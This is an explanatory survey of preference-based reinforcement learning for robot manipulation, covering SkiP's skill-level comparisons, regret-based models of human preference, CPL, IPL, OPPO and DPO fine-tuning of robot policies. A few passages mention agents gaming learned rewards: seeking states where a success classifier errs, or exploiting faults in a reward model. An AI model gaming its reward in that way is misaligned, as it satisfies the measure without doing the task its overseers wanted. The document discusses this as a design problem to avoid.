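Suppose the task is to open the microwave, but an early reward model mistakenly favours the kettle. The rewards below are invented for illustration.

| Choice | Clip A | R̂ | Clip B | R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reach for the microwave | 0.1 | reach for the kettle | 0.2 |
| 2 | grip the door handle | 0.1 | grip the kettle | 0.3 |
| 3 | pull | 0.2 | lift | 0.3 |
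| 4 | pull further | 0.1 | carry | 0.1 |
| 5 | let go | 0.0 | set down | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.5 | | 1.0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula is the same as before, with totals over skills in place of totals over actions:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(1.0)) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 2.72) ≈ 0.38

The teacher prefers A, which adds −log 0.38, or about 0.97, to the loss. The loss has a slope of size 0.62 with respect to each of the ten rewards, so training pushes the five rewards in clip A up and the five in clip B down equally. If each reward moves by 0.1, the totals swap to 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A rises to 62%. With 50 single actions per clip, changing each reward by 0.01 would have the same effect.

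Because the push is equal, letting go of the handle gains as much as pulling it, and one comparison cannot show which choice opened the door. The reward model has to learn the difference from other pairs, such as one where the arm grips the handle and lets go without pulling. It should need fewer such pairs to tell five rewards apart than to tell 50 apart, though Wang and colleagues do not test this separately from the other effects of using skills.

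### The teacher's measure of progress

The simulated teacher measures the distance d(s) = ‖s − s̄‖ between a state s and the state s̄ in which the task is complete, and it prefers the clip that makes more progress:

progress = d(first state) − d(last state)

The paper's formula swaps the two distances, which makes progress negative whenever the arm gets closer to the goal. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a teacher that followed the formula would train the agent to move away from the goal.

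This teacher suits the reward model unusually well. The progress over a whole clip is the sum of the progress during each skill, because the distances in between cancel:

d(s₀) − d(s₅₀) = [d(s₀) − d(s₁₀)] + [d(s₁₀) − d(s₂₀)] + … + [d(s₄₀) − d(s₅₀)]

A reward equal to the progress made during each skill therefore reproduces the teacher's ranking exactly, whatever the length of the clip, so the Bradley-Terry model's assumption about total reward holds by construction. This reward also prevents the agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly shutting and reopening the microwave door, since shutting it loses as much progress as reopening it gains.

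On tasks with several jobs, a distance of this kind favours whichever job moves the state furthest. Suppose the kettle is 0.8 from its target and the microwave door 0.6, with everything else in place. The total distance is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. Moving the kettle into place reduces it by 0.4, to 0.6, while opening the door reduces it by only 0.2, to 0.8. The teacher will therefore prefer the kettle clip, even if a person would consider the jobs equally important. The teacher also gives the same score to lifting the kettle and shoving it if both end in the same state.

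### Whether the policy stays near the skill prior

SkiP's paper is unclear about how the actor learns. The loss in its appendix is that of ordinary SAC, averaged over stored states and the policy's own choices:

α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a)

Minimising this loss raises Q and also the entropy of the policy, so the agent keeps trying a variety of actions. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two. SPiRL's actor instead minimises

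α KL( π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s) ) − Q(s, z)

where p(z | s) is the skill prior learned from the recordings. The same calculation that gave SkiP's weighted behaviour prior also gives the best policy under each loss. With the code z as the action, ordinary SAC leads to π(z | s) ∝ exp(Q/α), and SPiRL's loss leads to

π(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · exp(Q/α)

Early in training, Q is about the same for every code, so ordinary SAC chooses evenly across the whole range of codes, including many that make no sense in the current state. SPiRL's agent instead chooses as the human operators did. From the kitchen's starting state, it reaches for the microwave about 60% of the time and for the bottom burner about 10%. Q must be higher for the burner by α log 6, or about 1.8α, for the agent to choose it as often as the microwave.

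Pertsch and colleagues adjust α automatically so that the divergence from the prior settles near a target, which they set to 5 in the kitchen. A policy restricted to behaviours that make up a fraction q of the prior has a divergence of −log q, so a divergence of 5 corresponds to a fraction of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The agent can therefore specialise in behaviour that was quite rare in the recordings, but behaviour that almost never occurred still incurs a large penalty.

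This penalty matters a great deal. In one test, Pertsch and colleagues started the policy as a copy of the skill prior and then trained it with ordinary SAC. The entropy term soon pulled the policy away from the prior, and learning slowed substantially. In another test, they kept the penalty but started from a random policy. That agent learned the tasks, although more slowly, and it had to take all its choices from the prior for the first 500,000 steps.

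SkiP's experiments probably kept the penalty, although the loss printed in its paper omits it. Given these results, it would be surprising if SkiP had succeeded without the penalty. Wang and colleagues write that they built on SPiRL and used the same settings for training the agent, which include a target divergence. In the code that Pertsch and colleagues released for SPiRL, the main algorithm uses the penalty, and the version without a prior has a separate configuration. SkiP's appendix also presents its losses as general background, written for single actions rather than skills. However, SkiP's pseudocode refers to exactly those losses for updating the agent, so only SkiP's own code could settle the matter. *Skill-Critic* (Hao, 2023), a later method based on SPiRL, includes the penalty explicitly in its equations.

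The 120 extraction labels shape the movements that the decoder can produce. They also shape the agent's tendency to choose those movements, but only if the penalty is present.

### The six-task comparison

Wang and colleagues presented SkiP at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2021. They tested it on six kitchen tasks, each made up of one to three jobs. The easiest were opening the microwave or moving the kettle, and one of the hardest combined jobs involving the kettle, a burner and a cabinet.

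Wang and colleagues compared SkiP with three other agents. Atomic Preferences, based on PEBBLE, copies the expert recordings and then learns from comparisons of single actions. Flat Prior learns a prior over single actions, then trains on the true reward while staying close to that prior. The third agent is SPiRL itself, with expert recordings and the true reward. They treat it as an oracle because it has information that SkiP lacks.

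| Agent | Unit of choice | Recordings | Reward during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkiP | ten-step skill | half expert, half random, with 120 labels | learned from comparisons |
| Atomic Preferences | single action | expert only | learned from comparisons |
| Flat Prior | single action | expert only | true reward |
| SPiRL (oracle) | ten-step skill | expert only | true reward |

SkiP eventually matched the oracle on five of the six tasks, and was the only other agent to solve most of them. For most tasks it needed between 300 and 1,000 comparisons, or about two to eight batches of questions, depending on the task's difficulty. At the three to five seconds per question that contractors took in the 2017 experiments, the labelling would take between 15 minutes and an hour and a half per task. Each new task needs new comparisons, but the extraction labels are needed only once.

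Wang and colleagues suggest that extraction takes fewer labels because it is easier to tell structured from noisy behaviour in a fixed dataset than to judge task progress in a buffer that keeps changing. They also tested SkiP with three times as many labels, and it performed about the same. The paper does not specify which labels they tripled. Cho (2022), in the blog post *Paper review*, takes them to be the extraction labels, which would mean labelling 30% of the recordings instead of 10%. If so, the test shows that 120 extraction labels were enough, but it does not show whether the agent would benefit from more comparisons.

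### Separating the effects of skills and preferences

Cho calls SkiP a slight modification of PEBBLE in which only the length of the trajectory changes. This is close to accurate for the execution phase, except that it omits a probable penalty for straying from the skill prior. Although the change to the algorithm is small, the results differ greatly, and comparing the two methods gives some idea of why.

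The agents differ in whether they choose skills or single actions, in their recordings, and in their reward. Each of these has two options, and the experiment covers four of the eight possible combinations. SPiRL and Flat Prior both have expert recordings and the true reward, so they differ only in what they choose. The gap between them is therefore good evidence that skills matter, but it is unrelated to preferences. Pertsch and colleagues found the same gap in 2020, when their agent with a single-action prior learned only two of the four kitchen tasks.

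Atomic Preferences has cleaner recordings than SkiP, so SkiP's advantage cannot come from the data. But it is a weaker baseline than this suggests, because it uses the recordings only to initialize its policy. Pertsch and colleagues found that a policy initialized by copying recordings does not improve efficiently on long kitchen tasks even with the true reward, so Atomic Preferences would probably have failed whatever reward it received. A fairer baseline would keep the single-action policy close to a prior and train it on comparisons.

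SkiP matched the oracle's final performance on five tasks without the clean recordings or the true reward. This suggests that comparisons can replace the true reward once the agent has good skills. However, Wang and colleagues do not say what the oracle's true reward was. If it was the one in SPiRL's kitchen experiments, the oracle received a single reward for each completed job and nothing for partial progress. SkiP's teacher judged clips by their distance to the goal, which provides much denser information. SkiP may therefore have lost some performance through errors in its reward model and regained it through this denser guidance.

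To separate the effect of the recordings from that of the reward, one could run SkiP's weighted skills with the true reward and SPiRL's clean skills with a reward learned from comparisons. A third run, with a hand-written reward equal to the teacher's measure of progress, would show how much performance the agent loses by learning that measure from comparisons.

### Success labels and segment length

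Wang and colleagues also compared preferences with a simpler kind of feedback, in which the teacher indicates whether the agent has completed a job. A classifier learns to give a reward of 1 to a skill choice that completes a job and 0 to any other. Both versions used the same skills and number of questions. The agent trained with the classifier solved some tasks, but the agent trained on preferences did better on five of the six.

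This may be because success is rare at first. If one skill choice in 100 completes a job, a yes-or-no answer about success gives only about 0.08 bits of information on average, while a comparison gives a full bit if either clip is equally likely to be preferred. A comparison also covers ten skill choices across its two clips.

But SPiRL's agent, which had good skills and an exact reward, learned despite sparse rewards, so the success classifier's errors are probably part of the problem. In an episode with 30 skill choices, a classifier that wrongly reports success 1% of the time gives an average of 0.3 in undeserved reward, compared with 1 for completing the task. An agent trained on that reward may also learn to seek out states where the classifier is wrong.

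The test does not show that asking for comparisons is better than asking for success labels, because the two kinds of label also contain different information. The comparisons were based on distance to the goal, which the success labels did not include. Comparing clips by the number of jobs completed, or asking for a progress score, would change the form of the question without changing the information.

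Three runs per agent is also a small sample. The curves show one standard error on either side of the mean, but with three runs a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors each way. Considering the tasks together strengthens the evidence only a little. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good and a fair coin toss decided the winner on each task, preferences would still win at least five of six about 11% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe the gap as large on most tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation than the count alone would suggest.

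Wang and colleagues varied segment length only on the kettle, burner and cabinet task, again with three runs, and it made no clear difference. In PEBBLE's experiments, longer segments worked better than single steps on the four-legged robot, over ten runs. Lee and colleagues believe that longer segments give the reward model more context. The results are compatible, because even the shortest segment in SkiP, a single skill, lasts ten time steps. The simulated teacher may also have made length less important, because its measure of progress adds up in the same way over segments of any length. The finding may not carry over to human labels, since a person may find it hard to judge ten steps of movement without knowing what the arm does next.

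### Developments since 2021

No one seems to have published a replication of the six-task comparison, with labels from either a program or people. Later researchers have instead improved on separate parts of the method.

Work on skills has exposed the limits of the oracle that SkiP matched. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* reports that when the skill prior fits a kitchen task poorly, SPiRL can complete some of the subtasks but may turn on the stove when the task does not call for it, or fail to open the hinged cabinet. The paper's own method, which is newer, adds demonstrations of the task itself and completes all four subtasks, though it still sometimes fails through imprecise control. *Skill-based Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces SkiMo, which learns to predict the result of a whole skill and uses those predictions to plan. One of its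 test tasks goes from the microwave to the light to the two cabinets, an order that is rare in the recordings. These methods rely on a given reward for each task, so whether a reward learned from comparisons would be accurate enough for such tasks remains an open question.

Other methods have also reduced the number of labels without using skills. Hejna (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used data from other tasks to reduce the feedback needed during training by a factor of 20 on Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The method also worked on a real Franka arm and with human users, while SkiP's experiments included neither. SkiP reuses behaviour across tasks but trains a new reward model for each one, so the two approaches could in principle work together. On five Meta-World tasks, *Preference VLM* matched or exceeded PEBBLE with half as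 many human labels. These results cannot be ranked against SkiP's 300 to 1,000 comparisons because they come from different tasks, most of them much shorter.

*PIPER* continues the idea of a reward model over upper-level choices by applying it to subgoals. Its tasks include a kitchen, and its labels do not come from people. *S-EPOA* starts from skills that the agent learns without supervision and uses them to choose questions that a teacher can answer more easily.

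A more distant alternative represents each skill as a Python function instead of a code z. In *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (2025), a user describes a skill in words, and a language model writes the function and gives it a name such as "stack_blocks". The user then accepts the skill, rejects it or explains what to change. This lets a person judge a skill before the robot uses it for a task, whereas nobody can tell from SkiP's ten numbers what the arm is about to do. But the person has to specify each skill, while SkiP's teacher only has to recognise which of two clips is closer to the goal. Learning a new skill also becomes difficult when it involves more than six to eight steps and the robot has few skills to build on.

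## Learning from preferences without a reward model

SkiP fits a reward model to its comparisons and then trains a policy on that model's output. Three methods from 2023 train a policy without a separate reward model, and two of them also don't use reinforcement learning. The argument for omitting the reward model depends partly on what people mean when they call one clip better than another.

### What a comparison reports

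The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano's team applied it, assumes that people choose the clip with the higher sum of rewards, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, they propose instead that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

Let V*(s) be the return that the best policy expects from state s, and Q*(s, a) the return from taking action a first and following the best policy afterwards. Their difference, A* = Q* − V*, is the optimal advantage. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is

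regret = Σ [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ] = − Σ A*(s, a)

Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula but put the negative of the regret in place of the partial return. If every action has a certain outcome, the values in between cancel, which leaves

regret = V*(first state) − [ partial return + V*(last state) ]

The two accounts make different predictions even in simple cases. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away, so V* is −10. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return account gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the first clip and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the second, so the regret account gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

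Knox and colleagues also describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car ranks higher under the partial-return account because only the second has lost points so far.

SkiP's simulated teacher is closer to the regret account. If a task gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 before that, most clips have a partial return of zero. The teacher still ranks these clips by how much nearer the arm gets to the goal, which is similar to ranking them by the rise in V*.

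To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and loses a small amount for each step. The researchers presented the points as dollars and let the subjects practise. They then removed anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

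Regret predicted the answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This modest gap between regret and partial return is roughly the difference between giving a person's actual answer a probability of 57% and giving it 54%. In a more direct test, which used pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

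The account also affected what a program could learn from the answers. With 90 or fewer answers, reward functions fitted under the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the other account, but with about 180 or more, reward functions fitted under either account always did.

This is good evidence that people consider where a clip is heading, but it comes from one small grid whose rewards the subjects already knew. The regret account also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely with an unfamiliar robot, and that they prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they use.

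*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people's preferences depend on regret but the learning program assumes they depend on partial return. The "rewards" it learns are then estimates of A*. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) prove that using the exact A* as the reward leads to the same optimal policy as using the original reward. The mistake therefore need not spoil the result, but running reinforcement learning on A* wastes computation because A* already shows which action is best in each state.

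### Contrastive preference learning

Contrastive preference learning (CPL), the method that Hejna and colleagues propose, goes straight from the comparisons to the policy. It starts from soft actor-critic's best policy, which is proportional to exp(Q*/α) because of the bonus for entropy. Rescaling so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1 gives

π*(a | s) = exp( (Q* − V*) / α ) = exp( A* / α )

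where Q* and V* now include the entropy bonus. Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The advantage of an action is therefore a multiple of the log-probability that the best policy gives it. Substituting this into the regret account removes every mention of reward. For each clip, define the score

S = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The loss for a comparison is then

L = −log [ exp(S⁺) / ( exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻) ) ]

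where S⁺ is the score of the preferred clip and S⁻ that of the other. The only network to train is the policy, and the training is ordinary supervised learning.

In the example below, the teacher prefers the clip of the microwave. The probabilities are made up. When α and γ are both 1, exp(S) is the product of the action probabilities.

| Preferred clip | π before | π after | Other clip | π before | π after |
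|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach for the microwave | 0.2 | 0.3 | reach for the kettle | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| grip the door handle | 0.5 | 0.6 | grip the kettle | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| pull | 0.5 | 0.6 | lift | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.108 | Product | 0.10 | 0.048 |

Before training, the predicted chance of the teacher's answer is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 33%, and the loss is 1.10. After training, it is 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.048), or 69%, and the loss is 0.37. The update that improves the prediction also makes the arm more likely to reach for the microwave.

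Hejna and colleagues set α to 0.1 and used segments of 64 steps in their main experiments. With these settings, the policy predicts a preference with 90% confidence when it makes each action in the preferred segment about 1.4 times as likely, on average, as each action in the other segment.

Adding a constant to a reward model's outputs does not change the preferences it predicts. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, which rules out such a shift, but several policies can still fit the comparisons equally well when some actions are missing from the data. Hejna and colleagues give the example of three actions in a single state, where people compare only the first two and choose each equally often. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit these answers perfectly, but the second mostly takes an action nobody has judged, which on a robot could be a movement that appears in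 no recording.

They fix this by multiplying S⁻ by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the average loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

In the main test, the researchers trained policies for six Meta-World manipulation tasks to a success rate of about 50% and recorded 2,500 episodes per task. A simulated teacher compared segments by their regret, which it estimated from the value function of an agent that had mastered the task. The main competing method, P-IQL, fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then applies offline reinforcement learning.

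With 10,000 comparisons, CPL did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks when the policy received the simulator's state, and about as well on most tasks when it received camera images. Training from images took CPL 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL. The labels were generated to follow the regret account, which suits CPL, although P-IQL should also benefit because its reward model then approximates A*. The larger practical concern is labour, since 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours for each task at the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments.

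### Inverse preference learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the partial-return account and reinforcement learning but remove the reward network. Their method, IPL, starts from the equation that links rewards to the critic:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

An ordinary agent knows r and solves for Q. IPL turns the equation round:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

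If the critic gives an action a value of 5 and the next state is worth 4, the implied reward at γ = 0.99 is 5 − 3.96 = 1.04. IPL adds these implied rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts Q until the predictions match the answers. It alternates this step with updates to V, so that Q comes to describe the best policy rather than an arbitrary one.

Preferences do not determine the zero point of the reward scale, so Q can keep growing without fitting the preferences any better. For example, adding 0.1 to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged but raises Q by up to 10 at γ = 0.99. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalize the square of the implied rewards, which keeps them near zero. Without the penalty, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 74 to 10, where 100 is roughly expert performance.

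Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL against their own version of a conventional reward model on eight datasets with human comparisons. IPL scored higher on two, came within 5% on four, and was clearly worse on two. Its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 8.2 for the reward model. IPL matched the reward model more often than it beat it, so its main benefit is having one fewer network to tune. They also report that training can be less stable on some datasets, because the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it.

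### A code for preferred behaviour

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, present offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), which is the closest of the three methods to skill extraction. An encoder compresses a whole recorded trajectory into a code z, and a policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce the trajectory from that code. OPPO also learns one special code, z*, which stands for the behaviour people would like best. For each comparison, it minimises

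max( ‖z* − z⁺‖ − ‖z* − z⁻‖ + m, 0 )

where z⁺ is the code of the preferred trajectory, z⁻ the code of the other, and m a margin. Suppose z* lies at a distance of 2.0 from the preferred code and 2.5 from the other, and m is 1. The loss is 0.5, so although z* is already on the right side, training continues until the gap reaches 1. To act, the agent runs the policy with z fixed at z*.

OPPO's policy has the same form as a skill, and its encoder does much the same job as SPiRL's. But OPPO's code describes a whole trajectory instead of ten actions, and the agent keeps the same code throughout the trajectory. The result resembles a single long skill selected using people's comparisons, and the agent has no skill execution to learn. For a kitchen task with four jobs, z* would have to represent all four in order.

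To get a different behaviour, one could in principle keep the policy and use new comparisons to search for a new z*. However, the original comparisons also affect the encoder, so its codes may mainly separate behaviours by differences that mattered for the original task. When Kang and colleagues stopped the comparisons from affecting the encoder, the average score on three datasets fell from 67 to 61.

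The main test of OPPO covered nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, with a simulated teacher. OPPO averaged 79.7 points. A Decision Transformer, which generates actions to reach a requested return, averaged 79.4 with the true reward and 75.9 with a learned one. OPPO's policy scored only 64.7 when given the code of the best recorded trajectory instead of z*, so z* represents something better than a copy of that trajectory. OPPO's average on the three Hopper datasets dropped from 94 with the 50,000 labels used in the main test to 84 with 500.

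### Three methods, one set of human labels

All three methods also used the same published human comparisons for Hopper and Walker, with 100 or 500 answers per dataset. The last column gives the range of scores that different papers report for one conventional approach, a simple reward model followed by offline reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | CPL | IPL | OPPO | Simple reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
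| Hopper, medium and expert | 109.1 | 74.5 | 107.8 | 57.8 to 103.0 |
| Hopper, replay | 72.4 | 73.6 | 93.1 | 11.6 to 70.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 109.2 | 108.5 | 106.4 | 99.9 to 109.1 |
| Walker, replay | 48.3 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 68.8 to 72.1 |

On the Hopper data, scores depend more on who implemented the reward model than on whether a method uses one. The reward model that Hejna and Sadigh tuned averages 88 over the four datasets, ahead of CPL (85) and IPL (79) but behind OPPO (96). The comparison also favours CPL over IPL, because CPL's figures come from the best point in training and IPL's come from the end.

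CPL's low score on the Walker replay data may reflect how the data was labeled. According to Hejna and colleagues, a single person labeled it by following rules planned in advance, which may not match the regret account of preferences. CPL also had too few answers to learn from on their own, so the researchers first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. That network doesn't assign rewards to single actions, but like a reward model, it predicts preferences for pairs the person didn't label.

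### Fine-tuning pretrained robot policies

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, uses a loss close to CPL's. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is one step long and both start from the same state. It scores an action by how much more likely the policy makes it than a fixed reference policy μ does:

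L = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)) ],  D = log( π(a⁺ | s) / μ(a⁺ | s) ) − log( π(a⁻ | s) / μ(a⁻ | s) )

The coefficient β has the same role as α. The log-ratio for a whole trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios at each step. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to μ and halves that of the other. Then D is log 4, and at β = 1 the predicted probability of the teacher's answer is 80%.

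In robotics, μ is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The best policy under DPO's assumptions has the same form as SPiRL's, with μ in place of the skill prior p. SPiRL learns its prior from several hundred recordings of one kitchen, while VLA models learn from large collections of recordings from real robots.

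*STARE-VLA* (2025) applies this approach to two such models, OpenVLA-7B and pi0.5. It first fine-tunes each by imitation, then trains it on pairs of successful and failed trajectories with a DPO-style loss. A second version adds a margin for each stage of the task, which focuses the update on the stages where the two trajectories differ most. Suppose both runs reach the microwave and grip the handle equally well, but one loses its grip while pulling. A whole-trajectory loss would make the failed run's good reach less likely along with its bad pull. The stage margin leaves the reach and grip largely unchanged, as if a person had judged each skill separately.

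The label here records only whether an attempt succeeded, not how it was carried out. *SmoothVLA* (2026) notes that good human preferences over robot trajectories are expensive and slow to collect, which helps explain the appeal of labels that need no human judge.

Pairs are also harder to obtain on a real robot than in a simulator. *GRAPE* (2024) aligns policies using successful and failed trials, but *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the trials in such pairs must start from the same conditions, which it considers infeasible in the real world. A person can only approximately return a kettle to its starting position, whereas a simulator can do so exactly. The 2025 paper instead proposes learning from interventions, in which a person helps the robot while it works.

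Another way to avoid the problem is to label single trajectories. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) describes Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only a yes-or-no label for each sample, as in SkiP's extraction phase. It also describes relative preference optimization, which compares every good example in a batch with every bad one and weights the pairs by similarity.

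DPO shares CPL's weakness with actions outside the data. Its loss depends only on the gap D, so the successful trajectory can become less likely during training as long as the failed one's likelihood falls even more. The lost probability then goes to movements that appear in neither trajectory.

### Keeping or dropping the reward model

Dropping the reward model removes a source of error. Hejna and Sadigh describe how its mistakes pass to the critic and then to the policy. They also found that training the reward model for too few or too many steps made the final policy worse, and choosing the right number usually takes extra human comparisons for validation. Kang and colleagues add that a separately trained policy may exploit faults in the learned reward. Without a reward model, however, a person's wrong answer still affects the policy, and more directly.

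The best reason to keep a reward model is that it can score behaviour nobody has compared. SkiP's reward model, for example, scored every skill choice in the replay buffer, including many the teacher never saw. An agent can then try something new and find out at once whether it was an improvement. CPL, as tested, learns from a fixed set of recordings, and Hejna and colleagues leave to future work a version that gathers new behaviour.

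In CPL's own experiments, an agent that trained on a learned reward and explored for 3.84 million extra steps could not consistently beat CPL. But CPL's recordings came from policies that already succeeded about half the time, so there was little left to discover. *TGRPO* (2025) fine-tunes a VLA model with rewards while the model interacts with its environment, and reports better performance than imitation alone. *PrefPI* (2026) uses preferences over repeated rounds to move a policy beyond its original range of behaviour. The initial policy barely throws an object, and by round 14 it throws much further.

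A reward model can also be reused on a different robot. If it has learned that an open microwave door is good, it may still be useful after someone replaces the arm. CPL's policy specifies movements for the old arm, so it would need new comparisons. The reward model is less reusable if people compare behaviors by regret, because it has then learned the optimal advantage function, A*, which depends on what the robot can do.

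SkiP could adopt CPL's loss with few changes, since the loss applies to any policy whose choices have a computable probability, including one that chooses codes (later hierarchical methods do something similar with DPO). Each of SkiP's segments would contribute five log-probabilities, one per skill, and the skill prior could serve as μ. SkiP would no longer need R̂ or the critic. But its agent learned by trying chains of skills that no teacher had yet seen, and without R̂ it would have no score for those chains unless it asked a teacher about them.

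## Preferences over the high-level choices of a hierarchy

SkiP extracts its skills first and leaves them unchanged while a policy learns which ones to use. Many other agents learn the skills and the upper policy that directs them at the same time. Every few time steps, the upper policy sets a subgoal g based on the state, such as "gripper on the microwave handle", and a lower policy π(a | s, g) chooses actions to reach it. In some versions, the upper policy picks a skill from a list instead. The lower policy is usually rewarded for reaching its subgoal, and the upper policy is rewarded for the task. If preferences replace the task reward, people can judge the agent's plans and leave the movements to the lower policy.

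### Why training both levels at once is unstable

Suppose the task is to open the microwave, and the upper policy can send the gripper either straight to the handle or to a point in front of the door. The arm always finishes the task from the handle, but only half the time from the point in front of the door. The lower policy performs poorly at first and improves with training. The figures below are invented.

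| Subgoal | Expected return early in training | Expected return later |
|---|---|---|
| On the handle | 10% × 1 = 0.1 | 90% × 1 = 0.9 |
| In front of the door | 80% × 0.5 = 0.4 | 100% × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The upper policy correctly learns to avoid the handle, but a few thousand steps later avoiding it is a mistake, even though neither the task nor the kitchen has changed. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

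A replay buffer prolongs the mistake. If it holds 80 early attempts at the handle, of which 8 succeeded, and 20 recent attempts, of which 18 succeeded, the average return is 0.26, so the handle still looks worse than the point in front of the door. The upper policy then seldom chooses the handle, so the lower policy also gets little practice at reaching it.

Someone who thinks the handle is the right place for the gripper will think so whether or not the arm can reach it yet. A reward learned from such judgements would therefore not change as the lower policy improves, so the upper policy may choose subgoals that the lower policy cannot yet reach.

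### Judging the result of a grasp

*Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues, 2018) applied preferences to a hierarchy for robot grasping. The upper policy picks a grasp type (pinch, power or medium wrap) and where to hold the object. Each grasp type has its own lower policy, which outputs ten numbers for the position and orientation of the hand.

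The judge compares the results of two attempts. The program summarises each result by how far the object moved horizontally, how far it moved vertically and how much it turned. One reward model learns from the comparisons to score these results. A second model learns to predict the score from the grasp location and the ten motion numbers, so the robot can estimate how good a grasp will be before trying it.

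The models also estimate their own uncertainty, and the upper policy picks the option with the highest value of

μ + √β σ

where μ is the predicted score, σ its standard deviation and β a setting that controls how much the robot explores. Suppose a pinch has a predicted score of 0.6 ± 0.1 and a wrap 0.5 ± 0.3. With β = 1, the robot tries the wrap (0.8 against 0.7), because it knows less about it.

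This design largely avoids the instability. A given set of motion numbers has the same expected result even when the lower policy changes. The upper policy averages the predictions over the motions the current lower policy would produce, so its estimate improves as soon as the lower policy does. Each attempt also involves only one choice, so no later choices complicate its value.

In simulation, the grasp success rate rose from 58% to 89% after 250 attempts, averaged over three runs. This gain came from better lower policies. The upper policy was nearly optimal from the start because the program matched each object's shape against earlier successful grasps. Learning from preferences made the upper policy's choices worse at first, and they had only recovered by the end.

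Pinsler's team also tried asking the judge only when the answer was likely to change the reward model. On a simpler ball-throwing task, a strict threshold for asking cut the number of questions over 200 throws from about 60 to about 10, while the average reward fell from roughly 2.05 to 1.85. In both tasks, a program answered the questions using a hidden reward with random noise added.

Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative, hierarchical imitation, in which a person corrects the agent by naming the right high-level choice. That person has to know which grasp would work, whereas the judge in Pinsler's method only needs to see which of two grasps worked better.

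### Rating a choice before the robot moves

*Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) presents SEED, a method whose lower level does not learn. The robot has five skills: reach, pick, place, push and gripper release. All except gripper release take parameters, such as the coordinates of the object to pick up. Hand-written controllers carry out each skill by moving the gripper in straight lines between waypoints.

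The upper policy proposes a skill and its parameters, and the program marks the proposal on a camera image of the workspace. A human trainer rates it as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). In one example, the robot proposes to pick up a broom at a point too far from the handle, and the trainer rejects it. The robot carries out only the proposals rated good, so the trainer can reject a bad choice with a key press before it can cause a collision.

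In SEED, the trainer rates single choices instead of comparing them. A critic network learns to predict the rating Ĥ(s, a, x) of a skill a with parameters x in state s, and the upper policy shifts towards choices with a high predicted rating. The critic predicts only the rating of the current choice, whereas an ordinary critic would estimate the return, which includes later rewards. The trainer therefore has to plan ahead. For example, when the task is to put a toy in a drawer and close it, the trainer must know to reject closing the drawer first.

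Most early proposals are bad, which gives the critic few good examples to learn from. If 5 of the first 100 are good, a random batch of 20 contains one good example on average. SEED instead fills half of each batch with good examples.

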